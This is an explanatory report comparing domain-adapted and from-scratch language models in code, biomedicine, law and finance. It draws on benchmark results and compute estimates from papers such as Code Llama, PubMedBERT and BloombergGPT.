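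"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" suggests that the Python dataset was so large that the head start from English pretraining no longer mattered. The transfer formula supports this, although this case is far outside the range it was fitted to. By that formula, English pretraining is worth about 13 billion extra characters of Python to a 12-billion-parameter model that already has 159 billion, an increase of 8%.

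Codex did need training on code. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written problems in which a model writes a short function and a program tests it. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, while GPT models of similar size solved close to none. Codex also shows that developers can change a base model's tokenizer when they adapt the model. GPT-3's tokenizer handled the long runs of spaces in Python badly, so Chen and colleagues added tokens for them, which cut the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

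Two years later Meta ran a cleaner comparison. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) started from Llama 2, a general model trained on two trillion tokens, 80 billion of them code. They trained it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they also trained an identical network from random weights on the same 500 billion tokens. The from-scratch model finished with the loss that Code Llama had reached about halfway through, 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still widening.

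So plentiful data can't fully explain the Codex result, because Code Llama trained on five times as many tokens as Codex and still benefited from starting with a general model. The most obvious difference is the base model. Llama 2 had already been trained on a lot of code, whereas GPT-3 hadn't been trained specifically to write it. Another possible reason is that about 15% of Code Llama's training mix was ordinary language or discussion of code, where starting with a general model should help most. Neither team tested these explanations.

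The size of the benefit also suggests that the 2021 constants are out of date. Even with the constants for mixed English and code, the transfer formula gives about 17 billion characters for a model and dataset like Code Llama's. The measured saving of 240 billion tokens is closer to a trillion characters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first measures the size of a dataset and the second the length of a training run. Still, Llama 2 was trained on several hundred times as much text as the models used to derive the formula, and a better-trained base should transfer more.

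Whether this makes adaptation cheap depends on who pays for the pretraining. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, more than eight for each token that Rozière and colleagues saved by starting from it. An organisation that had to pay for both stages and wanted only code would have done better to spend the money on a longer training run from scratch. Almost nobody is in that position, because Llama 2's weights were free to download.

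The same paper's benchmark scores show how adapted, from-scratch and general models compared at the time. MBPP is another set of short Python problems.

| Model | Type | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | general | 12.2% | 20.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | general | 30.5% | 45.4% |
| StarCoder Base 15.5B | from scratch on code | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| Code Llama 13B | adapted from Llama 2 | 36.0% | 47.0% |
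| Code Llama – Python 7B | adapted, then trained on more Python | 38.4% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4 | general, much more capable | 67.0% | – |

The 7-billion-parameter Python specialist beat a general model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. StarCoder, which was trained from scratch, did better on one of the two tests, and an adapted model of similar size did better on the other. GPT-4, which OpenAI did not build specifically for code, scored far higher than all of them on HumanEval. In these comparisons, whether a specialist was adapted or trained from scratch mattered less than whether the general model it competed with came from the same generation.

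### A contest system and the general model that overtook it

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) later compared a specialist model directly with a general successor. The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of o1, a general model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI specialised o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The successor, o3, was OpenAI's next general model.

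The team made o1-ioi by training o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and designing an elaborate procedure for choosing answers. They split every contest problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them. It then ranked the groups by a formula whose weights the team had tuned on earlier olympiads, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

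On Codeforces, a contest website that rates competitors much as chess does, each addition helped:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on code only | 1807 |
| with a filter that rejects programs failing the public tests | 2092 |
| with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version, no hand-designed procedure | 2724 |

Three quarters of o1-ioi's gain came from hand-designed selection, and o3 scored 510 points higher without any such selection. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, around the middle of the field. When OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, it scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. The team generated about a thousand programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow but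 simple one for the same problem and comparing their answers.

This closely follows the pattern in Sutton's essay. Human knowledge of contests gave an immediate gain, and then a general method with more computation made that knowledge unnecessary. But o3 had received much more reinforcement learning than o1, so the comparison doesn't show what the same contest-specific work would have added to o3. It also doesn't involve training from scratch, since o1-ioi was an adapted general model.

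Later results show that specialising still helps when it starts from a newer base model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model, by generating, grouping and ranking many programs. This kind of procedure, which o3 had made unnecessary, was useful again to people with a weaker model.

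The same Nvidia group then tested how much contest training adds. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) gathered 22,000 contest problems, had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions, and trained two of Nvidia's own general models on them. The smaller model activates 3 billion parameters per token and the larger 55 billion. On the 2025 problems, with a single attempt, the small model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points, above the untuned large model's 45.5%. The large model reached 50.7% after much lighter tuning. Ficek and colleagues concluded that lightly adapting a stronger base can beat heavily adapting a weak one, if the owner can afford to run the stronger model.

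For the 2026 olympiad, they retrained the large model on solutions by GLM-5.2, a stronger general model. This raised its score on the 2025 problems to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. They then compressed the model, which made it 3.7 times faster but lowered its single-attempt accuracy by 6.6 points. They accepted the lower accuracy because they could use the speed to generate more programs. Running live during the contest on up to 760 GPUs, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

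It is hard to say how much of that came from specialising. Repeat runs without the last contest-specific changes to the selection procedure averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495 to 545.8, so those changes may have added nothing. The contest training did improve the base model, but the main results don't include a run of GLM-5.2 with the same procedure. GLM-5.2 was better at single attempts, so it might have done as well or better without any contest training.

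### How coding products use general models in 2026

Contest problems come with exact rules and automatic scoring, but commercial coding assistants have to handle vague requests in large, unfamiliar codebases. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trained a specialised coding model for this work. The model is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

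The team chose Kimi K2.5 as the base model after testing candidates on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state and predicting Cursor's private code, and considering how much each would cost to run. They then trained it further on a large data mix that was mostly code. Its loss on Cursor's code kept falling, in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training. Kimi K2.5 had already been trained on a great deal of code, so this is evidence that domain data can still improve a strong general model.

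To check whether a lower loss leads to better work, the team trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. The team then trained Composer 2 itself with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using the same tools it would have inside the editor.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests of software work. The team describes these scores as comparable to those of the best systems. Cursor's own benchmark is more realistic, since it uses tasks from its engineers' real sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public tests. But Cursor wrote the benchmark for its own product, so a high score there is weaker evidence that Composer would beat a general model in somebody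 else's codebase.

Its successor, Composer 2.5, came out in May 2026 on the same base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the model's total computation. The comparable share for the Southeast Asian SEA-LION model was about 1%. Adapting a general model can therefore be a very large project, and when it takes up so much of the computation, using somebody else's pretraining saves the owner much less. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that Composer 2.5 was competitive, placing third on an independent index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

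Cursor then announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much computation. The plan was to include data beyond coding, according to notes on a Cursor talk by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Their first joint release, Grok 4.5, came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company built for more than software engineering. It was trained on trillions of tokens from Cursor's users and their coding agents, along with research papers, science problems and other office work. Cursor had an enormous private coding dataset and access to one of the world's largest computing clusters, and it used them to help build a general model rather than a specialised one.

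SpaceX has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that its terminal tool now also runs models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several open-weight models. OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, but postponed the cutoff without setting a new date. Because a supplier can withdraw its model, a company has good reason to keep one of its own, and an adapted open-weight model is enough.

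## Biomedical text, 2019 to 2021: when training from scratch won

The strongest early evidence for training from scratch comes from biomedical text. In 2020, a team at Microsoft Research trained a model only on abstracts of medical papers, and it beat both the standard general model and a version of that model adapted to medicine. All of these models are tiny and old by 2026 standards, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, but the reasons for it help explain when a niche model can beat a general one.

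### What a BERT-style encoder does

The standard general model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT is an encoder, so it reads a whole passage at once and turns each token into a list of numbers representing the token's meaning in that passage. It doesn't write text. During pretraining, the training program hides about 15% of the tokens, and BERT predicts them from the tokens on both sides.

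To use an encoder, the owner has to add a small output layer and fine-tune the model on labelled examples, because BERT-style models can't learn a task from a prompt, as *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* points out.

Biomedical researchers mostly wanted encoders for extracting facts from papers. In named entity recognition, the model marks the tokens that name a gene, drug or disease. In relation classification, it labels the relationship between two such entities in a sentence. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a position on a gene may predict a disease. The paper replaces both names with placeholders, so the model has to rely on the sentence's wording rather than on memorised pairs of names.

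The usual score for these tasks is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

### Three biomedical versions of BERT

Lee and colleagues made BioBERT by continuing to pretrain BERT on PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts. In *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained a model of the same size from random weights on scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest from computer science. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) trained PubMedBERT from random weights on PubMed abstracts alone, which took about five days on 16 GPUs.

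Gu and colleagues also built a benchmark, BLURB, from 13 biomedical datasets covering six types of task. The BLURB score is the average over the six types.

| Model | Starting weights | Pretraining text | Vocabulary | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | random | 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books | general | 76.11 |
| RoBERTa | random | 160 GB of general text, ten times BERT's | general | 76.46 |
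| SciBERT | random | 3.2 billion tokens of scientific papers | scientific | 78.86 |
| BioBERT | BERT | 4.5 billion words of PubMed abstracts | general | 80.34 |
| PubMedBERT | random | 3.2 billion words of PubMed abstracts | biomedical | 81.16 |

RoBERTa trained on ten times as much general text as BERT but scored only a third of a point higher. Training BERT further on PubMed raised its score by more than four points. The two models that trained on PubMed differ by just 0.82 points.

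### How a vocabulary splits a word

Gu and colleagues attribute much of PubMedBERT's advantage to its vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer has about 30,000 entries, chosen to suit Wikipedia and books. It splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four pieces (na-lo-xon-e) because the word isn't in its vocabulary. SciBERT's tokenizer splits it into three (nal-oxo-ne), and PubMedBERT's keeps it whole.

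A model with the general vocabulary therefore has to use some of its limited capacity to piece the drug's name together. Its inputs are also longer. On a test about drug interactions, the average input was 106 tokens with the general vocabulary and 76 with the biomedical one.

Lee and colleagues knew about this problem when they built BioBERT. They kept BERT's vocabulary because it let them reuse BERT's weights, and because a model can still learn to represent a new word from its fragments.

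### Separating vocabulary from starting weights

PubMedBERT differs from BioBERT in both its vocabulary and its starting weights. To separate the two, Gu and colleagues trained further versions:

| Pretraining | Vocabulary | Total computation | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text, then PubMed (BioBERT) | general | full | 80.34 |
| General text, then PubMed | biomedical | full | 80.03 |
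| PubMed only | biomedical | half | 80.23 |
| PubMed only (PubMedBERT) | biomedical | full | 81.16 |

The biomedical vocabulary barely helped a model that had started on general text. When the team ran its own continued pretraining from BERT with the general vocabulary, the model scored 79.96, less than a tenth of a point below the version with the biomedical vocabulary. Dropping the general stage and using its computation on PubMed instead added 1.13 points. Beltagy and colleagues found something similar with SciBERT, which beat BERT by 2.11 points on their tests. The new vocabulary and fresh start together accounted for only 0.60 of those points, and Beltagy's group suspected that the scientific corpus mattered most.

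The 1.13 points are also weaker evidence for starting from random weights than they appear. "Full" computation includes the general stage, and BERT's users could download the weights from that stage for free. Someone who paid only for the PubMed stage would have got 80.03 or 80.34 starting from general weights and 80.23 starting from random ones, which is a tie. Gu and colleagues didn't test a model that started from BERT and then trained on PubMed for the full time.

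Nearly all of the 1.13 points also come from two small tests, one with 20 sentence pairs and the other with 140 yes-or-no questions. PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT is more convincing, since it scored higher on 11 of the 13 datasets. But part of that lead came from hiding whole words during pretraining, whereas the original BERT method often hid only part of a word. Without this change, PubMedBERT scored 79.62, below BioBERT. *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Tinn and Cheng, 2021) later raised PubMedBERT's score to 82.75 by fine-tuning it more carefully, a gain about twice as large as its lead over BioBERT.

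So training from scratch did win, but narrowly. What mattered far more was training on biomedical text at all.

### Continued pretraining in other fields

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether domain text also helps outside medicine. They continued pretraining RoBERTa separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, making about one pass over each corpus. They then fine-tuned each model on two classification tasks from its field. To check whether any extra training would have helped, they also tested a model adapted to an unrelated field.

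| Field | Task | RoBERTa | Adapted to the right field | Adapted to an unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine | roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science | purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science | relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News | partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
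| News | topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews | positive or negative | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

The right field helped on seven of the eight tasks, and the wrong one usually hurt. The gains were mostly larger in the two scientific fields, whose common words overlap least with RoBERTa's original training text. An owner can check this overlap before paying for any training. (The 12-point gain on citations is less solid than it looks, since that test has only 139 examples.)

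Gururangan and colleagues also found a method that needs much less compute, which is to continue pretraining on only the task's unlabelled text. This beat adaptation to the whole field on five of the eight tasks. They didn't train any models from scratch, so their results support training on domain text but don't show whether it's better to start from a general model or from scratch.

In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) compared both routes in law, where legal pretraining had previously helped little. They suspected that the existing tests were too easy or not specific enough to law, so they built CaseHOLD, a harder test with about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a passage from a court decision that cites an earlier case, and the model picks which of five statements describes what the earlier court held.

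They pretrained on 3.4 million US court decisions. They also trained an ordinary BERT for twice as long on general text, so that the legal models wouldn't look better just because they had trained for longer. The last three models below all had the same number of training steps.

| Model | Sentences that overrule a case | Unfair terms of service | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.8 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
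| BERT, twice the general training | 95.8 | 77.3 | 62.3 |
| BERT, then court decisions | 96.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| From scratch on court decisions, legal vocabulary | 97.4 | 78.7 | 69.5 |

Training from scratch did best on all three tasks, beating continued pretraining by 1.5 points on CaseHOLD. On the terms of service task, further training on general text improved BERT more than further training on court decisions did, probably because consumer contracts don't read much like judgments. Without the model given extra general training as a control, the continued model's improvement over BERT would have looked like a benefit of legal text.

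Zheng and colleagues concluded that domain pretraining is worthwhile when a task is hard, resembles the pretraining text and has few labelled examples. With one labelled example from CaseHOLD, legal pretraining raised the score by 17.6 points, and the advantage shrank as they added more examples. They also proposed a quick way to measure how close a task is to the domain, by comparing the losses of a general and a legal model on it before fine-tuning. This method only helps if somebody has already trained a legal model.

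### Why a niche model could win

The argument for adapting a general model assumes that it was trained with far more computation and data than a domain-specific model, which wasn't true in 2020. BERT and PubMedBERT both had about 100 million parameters, and each trained on a little over three billion words. In law, the domain-specific corpus was 37 GB and the general one was 15 GB. A university or company could match BERT's pretraining in about a week, using only text relevant to its field.

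PubMed was also large for a model of that size. The transfer formula that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to Python gives a rough estimate of the benefit of general pretraining. For a model with 100 million parameters and PubMedBERT's 21 billion characters of text, English pretraining is worth about 1.5 billion extra characters, or 7% more text. Medical abstracts are closer to ordinary English than Python is, so the true benefit was probably larger, but it was still small.

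### Small encoders in 2025 and 2026

General encoders have since been trained on far more text. ModernBERT, released in late 2024, was trained on two trillion tokens, about 600 times as much text as BERT, and accepts passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. Developers of medical encoders now mostly start from ModernBERT.

In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) continued ModernBERT's pretraining on a corpus of 53.5 billion tokens, mostly biomedical papers with some clinical notes. Training the smaller version took four days on eight GPUs. Including repeated passes, the model trained on about 170 billion tokens, roughly 8% of the number used in ModernBERT's original pretraining.

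| Model | Parameters | Chemical–protein relations | Conditions in patient notes | Social history | Finding personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 110 million | 89.5 | 26.6 | 55.8 | 74.3 |
| ModernBERT base | 150 million | 89.5 | 48.4 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT base | 150 million | 89.9 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 82.7 |
| ModernBERT large | 396 million | 90.2 | 58.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 |

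Plain ModernBERT now matches BioBERT at identifying relations in published abstracts, and further biomedical training adds only 0.4 points. On patient notes, further training added between four and ten points and brought the small model level with or above a general model more than twice its size. The gain was likely larger on patient notes because ModernBERT had already been trained on many scientific papers but few private hospital notes.

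Adaptation can also make a model worse at a task. Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, adapted the same base model, ModernBERT, to abstracts, hospital notes and medical codes. In Sounack and colleagues' tests, their model scored 44.4 at finding personal details, compared with 78.3 for plain ModernBERT. One possible cause is that the hospital notes in its training data had placeholders in place of names. Sounack and colleagues added datasets with realistic invented names to avoid this problem.

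PubMedBERT remains competitive with newer encoders. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, compared encoders on 11 English biomedical tasks. PubMedBERT averaged 77.0, ahead of plain ModernBERT at 74.9 and level with BioClinical ModernBERT, and it had the best score on three tasks with short texts. Their own adapted models averaged higher, at 78.0 for the small version and 78.7 for the large one. They temporarily switched to next-token prediction during continued pretraining, which helped a little in English and more in French, where the base model had seen no biomedical sources. SciBERT is also still in use, for instance as the base model in *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025).

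None of these newer English comparisons tests a from-scratch model against an adapted one on the same data. *The Word and the Way* (He, Frei and Schmitt, 2026) did so in German, with 13.5 GB of medical text, over a third of it translated from English hospital notes. It found that training from scratch worked well for highly specialised clinical text, while continued pretraining suited medical text in more ordinary language. So the old result can still hold for small encoders whose target text is unusual enough.

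An organisation could also skip domain pretraining and fine-tune a modern general encoder. Meher (2026) tested this in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* by classifying incidents in the Global Terrorism Database into nine types of attack. ModernBERT, the general encoder, took about four hours to fine-tune on one GPU and got 75.46% right. ConfliBERT, an older encoder pretrained on text about armed conflict, got 79.34%.

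ConfliBERT and ModernBERT were nearly equal on bombings and kidnappings. On hijackings, which make up 0.4% of the test data, ConfliBERT's F1 was 0.70 and ModernBERT's was 0.37. Meher concludes that the gap is concentrated in rare types and that most researchers can manage with fine-tuning alone. But assassinations make up 7.4% of the data, and ConfliBERT scored 0.79 on them to ModernBERT's 0.66, so someone studying political killings would want ConfliBERT. The models also differ in design and age, so the gap can't be attributed to domain pretraining alone. Continuing ModernBERT's pretraining on conflict text might have closed it.

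Meher also prompted several generative models with the list of attack types but no examples. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 65.85% of a 2,000-incident sample correctly, about ten points below the fine-tuned ModernBERT. It was a fast, cheap model, and a leading one from late 2026 would probably do better. But whether an incident counts as an assassination or an armed assault depends partly on the database's own coding rules, which the fine-tuned encoders could learn from 170,000 labelled incidents.

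## Finance: BloombergGPT and its general rivals

In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, the first large language model built for finance. Pretraining it took about 53 days on 512 GPUs, compared with five days on 16 GPUs for PubMedBERT. Unlike the medical encoders, BloombergGPT can take on a new task from a prompt. OpenAI also released GPT-4 that March, and within a few months researchers had compared it with BloombergGPT.

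### A corpus that is half financial

Wu and colleagues wanted one model that would lead on financial tasks and still be competitive on general ones. Bloomberg's teams work on a wide range of language tasks, which favours a general model, but most of those tasks involve finance. Earlier scientific and medical models had convinced the team that general models couldn't replace specialised ones. Those specialised models were mostly trained only on domain text, so mixing 363 billion financial tokens with 345 billion general ones was new at this scale.

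Another developer could have collected much of the financial half of BloombergGPT's training data, though not easily. About 82% of that half came from web pages on sites that Bloomberg had chosen for their financial content. Company filings supplied 4%, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis supplied 1.4%.

Even so, Bloomberg ran short of data. The team had a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours and used scaling laws published by DeepMind researchers in 2022 to estimate how best to divide it between model size and data. The estimate was 50 to 53 billion parameters and 1.1 to 1.2 trillion tokens, but Bloomberg had only 709 billion tokens. It could have added more general text, but Wu and colleagues didn't want finance to fall below half of the corpus. They settled on 50.6 billion parameters, planned a single pass over the data, and kept about 30% of the budget for failures and restarts.

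Wu and colleagues didn't finish the pass through the training data. The loss on held-out text stopped improving late in the run, and lowering the learning rate three times didn't help for long. The final model was trained on 569 billion tokens, about half the recommended amount. They note that much longer training might still have improved it.

Training from scratch also let Bloomberg design its own tokenizer, which had been one of PubMedBERT's supposed advantages. But the team built the tokenizer on the Pile, a public collection of general text, code and academic papers, not on financial documents. The tokenizer has 131,072 entries, more than twice the usual number at the time, and some span several words. BLOOM, a general model, would have needed about 10% more tokens for the same financial text.

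### Checking the computation

Wu and colleagues report 2.36 × 10^23 operations in total. The common rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a lower figure:

6 × 50.6 billion × 569 billion ≈ 1.73 × 10^23

The gap comes mostly from a way of saving memory. During training, each token costs about two operations per parameter on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and four on the backward pass, when the program works out how to change the weights. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. BloombergGPT's GPUs didn't have enough memory to keep them all, so they discarded most of them and ran the forward calculations again when needed. That adds two more operations:

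8 × 50.6 billion × 569 billion ≈ 2.30 × 10^23

The remaining 2 to 3% is probably attention, the part of the network that compares tokens with one another, which the rule leaves out. The reported total also agrees with the speed of the hardware. The 512 GPUs each averaged 102 trillion operations a second over 139,200 steps of 32.5 seconds, or 2.36 × 10^23 operations in total. The fairer number for comparing BloombergGPT with other models is 1.73 × 10^23, because the repeated calculations added nothing to the model's training.

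### Results against the general models of its time

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models whose weights they could get. They gave every model the same prompts, which included a few worked examples for most tasks but no task descriptions.

| | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.6 billion | 20 billion | 66 billion | 176 billion |
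| Training computation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Questions about earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 36.3 |
| Sentiment towards a company or topic (FiQA) | 75.1 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51.1 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 50.3 |
| Headlines about gold | 82.2 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| Names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| **Average of the five public tasks** | 62.5 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
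| Bloomberg's own sentiment tests | 62.5 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Bloomberg's own tests of finding names | 62.6 | 59.8 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Bloomberg's own tests of giving stock tickers | 64.8 | 39.3 | 58.8 | 45.4 |

BloombergGPT won four of the five public tasks, and on average it beat BLOOM by eight points with less than half the computation. The comparison is somewhat tilted in BloombergGPT's favor, because BLOOM is multilingual and only about a third of its training data was English. BloombergGPT did well in finance without being weaker in general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it scored 39.2, level with BLOOM and above the other two models, although GPT-3 had scored 43.9 in 2020.

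The largest gaps were on Bloomberg's own sentiment tests. Financial sentiment has its own conventions. For example, a headline about a company cutting 10,000 jobs sounds bad, but investors may welcome it. On news about companies, BloombergGPT scored 79.6 and the general models scored between 14 and 21. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33, so besides knowing less about finance, the general models probably applied the wrong convention or kept choosing one label. BloombergGPT had probably also seen some of the test documents during pretraining, though without their labels.

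The team also measured how well each model predicted financial documents dated later than the training data. BloombergGPT's lead was largest on company filings. Wu and colleagues suggest that general training sets had left filings out because most are PDFs, even though anyone can download them. Despite this lead, BloombergGPT came last of the four models at finding names in filings, scoring 58.8 against BLOOM's 64.9. It came first at turning company names into stock tickers, with 66.7.

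These results are good evidence that financial text helps, but weaker evidence for starting from random weights, because Wu and colleagues didn't also continue pretraining a general model on the same corpus. BLOOM would have been the obvious candidate, since BloombergGPT copied its basic design, but it was weak by later standards. The general models that Bloomberg could have adapted were much worse than the closed ones, so the decision to train from scratch was more reasonable than it looks now.

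### GPT-4 on the same tasks

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares OpenAI's models, as of July 2023, with BloombergGPT and the best small models trained for each task. The researchers, from Queen's University and J.P. Morgan, had no access to BloombergGPT, so they took its scores from Bloomberg's paper.

| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
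|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA | 43.41 | 59.86 | 76.48 | 61.24 (FinQANet) |
| FiQA sentiment | 75.07 | 78.33 | 88.11 | 87.09 (RoBERTa-large) |
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 (FinBERT) |
| Headlines about gold | 82.20 | 74.84 | 86.00 | 95.36 (BERT) |
| Names in financial agreements | 60.82 | 51.52 | 56.71 | 82.70 (CRF) |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons. It led by 33 points on ConvFinQA but by less than four points on headlines. ConvFinQA requires a model to calculate with figures from an earnings report and follow a conversation about them.

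BloombergGPT did better at finding names, by about four points. Its financial training is unlikely to be the reason, because GPT-NeoX, a general model trained with a third of the computation, scored 60.98 on the same task. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions, as OpenAI did, helps them answer questions but does little to help them mark up text.

The last column reflects worse on BloombergGPT than GPT-4's scores do, because a small model trained for the task beat it on all five tasks. BERT also beat GPT-4 by nine points on headlines. The best model for names was a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method that isn't a language model. It scored 82.70 after training on similar agreements but only 17.20 after training on general news, so its success depended on having the right labelled examples. Bloomberg had wanted a single model that needed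 no training for each new task. Nobody in these comparisons fine-tuned BloombergGPT, though doing so might well have closed the gap.

Small models also had limits. On FinQA, a set of single questions about earnings reports, FinQANet scored 68.90, while GPT-4 scored 78.03 when it wrote out its reasoning. ChatGPT did worse than FinQANet overall but beat it by 32% to 23% on questions that needed more than two steps of calculation. Finance professionals scored 91.16. ChatGPT still made elementary mistakes, such as adding $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million and getting $3,672 million, $1 billion too much.

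### Why the comparison can't settle the argument

Comparing BloombergGPT with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of financial data, because almost everything else about the models differed too. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but training GPT-3 took 1.8 times as much as training BloombergGPT, and GPT-4 was a far larger effort. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, while Bloomberg trained its model only to predict text.

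The tests also differed. Li and colleagues used the same number of worked examples as Bloomberg on four of the tasks, but they wrote their own prompts and had to make their own test splits for the sentiment data. Their headline test had six categories and Bloomberg's had nine, which could easily explain a four-point gap on headlines. On ConvFinQA, the difference in method put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Bloomberg supplied the correct answers to earlier questions in each conversation, whereas Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, including any mistakes. GPT-4's 33-point lead is therefore probably real and may be an underestimate.

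None of this mattered much to a bank choosing a model in July 2023, because GPT-4 was available and better at most of the work. But the comparison doesn't show that financial pretraining was useless, since a model as large as GPT-4 trained partly on Bloomberg's archive might have beaten both GPT-4 and BloombergGPT.

### FinGPT and the cost of staying current

*Data-centric FinGPT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that training from scratch suits finance badly because financial knowledge goes out of date so fast. It estimates that training BloombergGPT took 650,000 GPU-hours, or $2.67 million at Amazon's price of about $4.10 an hour. As an alternative, it presents FinGPT, a set of open tools for collecting fresh financial text from more than 34 sources and fine-tuning a general model on it. According to the paper, a round of fine-tuning can cost as little as $262 with LoRA and a more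 compressed variant. The paper also proposes using stock price reactions to news as a training signal in place of human labels.

Bloomberg's own paper contains a good example of the problem. To show the value of financial training, Wu and colleagues asked several models to name the heads of companies. BloombergGPT correctly named Greg Becker of Silicon Valley Bank, and the general models didn't. The bank collapsed in March 2023, the month the paper came out. (Researchers who test trading strategies on past data may prefer an outdated model, since it can't know what happened next.)

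The $262 does not include the cost of the base model, and retrieval is probably better than light fine-tuning for giving a model the latest news. But a model trained from scratch falls behind quickly. In 2025, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B, which a bank can download for free, cost about as much as BloombergGPT, at half the price per GPU-hour. By the six-operations rule, its pretraining used about six times as much computation.

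### What Bloomberg uses now

When BloombergGPT launched in 2023, the trade publication A-Team Insight quoted Bloomberg's chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, as saying it would let the company "tackle many new types of applications" and would work better out of the box than custom models for each application.

In April 2026, Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's Terminal products, told A-Team Insight for *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that BloombergGPT is a research model and is "not used at all in any of our products". He didn't say why. His is the only direct statement about what happened to the model, but Bloomberg's descriptions of its newer system are consistent with what he said.

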